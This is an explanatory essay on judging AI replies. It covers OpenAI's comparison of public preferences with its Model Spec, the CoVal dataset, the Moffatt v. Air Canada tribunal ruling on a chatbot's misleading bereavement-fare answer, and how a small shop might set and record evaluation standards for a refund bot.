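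To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec's text. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and that model had learned from human preferences during training. As OpenAI acknowledges, this training probably affected how the model read the rules, so the figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches people's preferences.

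The team tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher saw that participants would want a reply to pick up on an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't read the reasons of a million people.

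Proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the outcome:

| Subject | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the Spec allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them |
| Political content tailored to individuals | Declined to allow it, despite support from many participants, because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale |
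| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed it until further research and product work, although a large share of participants supported it |

So the public influenced the wording of a rule, but OpenAI kept the final say on the two riskier changes. There is a fair argument for that, since participants judged one reply at a time, and a person who likes a tailored political message hasn't considered what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. OpenAI could see that risk and would be responsible for the consequences. Still, this was consultation, and OpenAI chose both the prompts and which answers to accept. It didn't show participants the final proposals, and it lists legitimacy among the project's limitations.

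An average also hides the reasons people disagree. OpenAI has released a dataset called CoVal, which contains the criteria participants wrote for individual prompts, so researchers can see which values people disagree about. For example, some want empathy and others want directness. A shop could learn the same thing by showing 20 customers two versions of a refusal and asking why they prefer one. It would still have to decide what to do if ten want sympathy and ten want the answer in the first line.

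### A tribunal rules on a chatbot's promise

The support lead, the customers and the model's supplier can all have opinions on what makes a good reply, but none of them can make the final decision on what the shop owes someone who relied on a bad one. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a small claim about such a reply in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had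 used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the company was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for the whole site. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the company, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another or to check the parts against each other.

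Rivers found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly gave untrue or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was for the difference in fares and the rest was for interest and tribunal fees.

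The decision holds a company to a standard of reasonable care, so its chatbot doesn't have to be perfect. Rivers didn't need to decide how much testing that standard would take, because Air Canada gave no information about what sort of chatbot it was. It isn't clear that a language model wrote the reply. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company with better evidence might do better. A small-claims tribunal's decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

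The decision settled which of these two parties bore the cost of a promise that Air Canada's chatbot made and the company didn't intend. It moved the loss from the customer to the company. A similar rule would change the refund shop's earlier calculation. If the shop had to repay £40 to everyone it wrongly refused, it would have a financial reason to check any refusal with more than a 1.2% chance of being wrong. But few people go to a tribunal over £40. If one in 50 did, the expected cost of a wrong refusal would rise only from £2 to £2.80, leaving out legal fees, and the shop would check refusals above about 18%. The law protects the other 49 customers mainly if the shop follows it even when paying the occasional claim would cost less.

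The case also shows that groundedness is still a useful measure. Checking the chatbot's reply against Air Canada's own bereavement page should have caught the mistake, though the shop can't use such a check to decide whether to make exceptions for late parcels.

Courts are also slow. The tribunal ruled 15 months after the chatbot's reply. Regulators can ask questions sooner, and the Georgetown Law brief gives an idea of what they might ask, because its authors had worked as technologists at American enforcement agencies. It raises the questions of who was accountable for authorising the GPT-4o update's release, which measurements OpenAI used, and what level the update had to reach.

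A small shop could answer those questions about its refund feature if it recorded its decisions as it made them. The interviewee whose colleagues settled on groundedness wanted to keep "a portfolio of records made of decisions" for much the same purpose. The shop might record that the support lead chose the criteria after reading 100 replies, that the owner accepted a 90% pass rate, and that a colleague checks every doubtful refusal because the customer would otherwise bear the loss. If the owner is reluctant to sign the last part, there may be a problem with the pass mark that the support lead's grades could not have shown.
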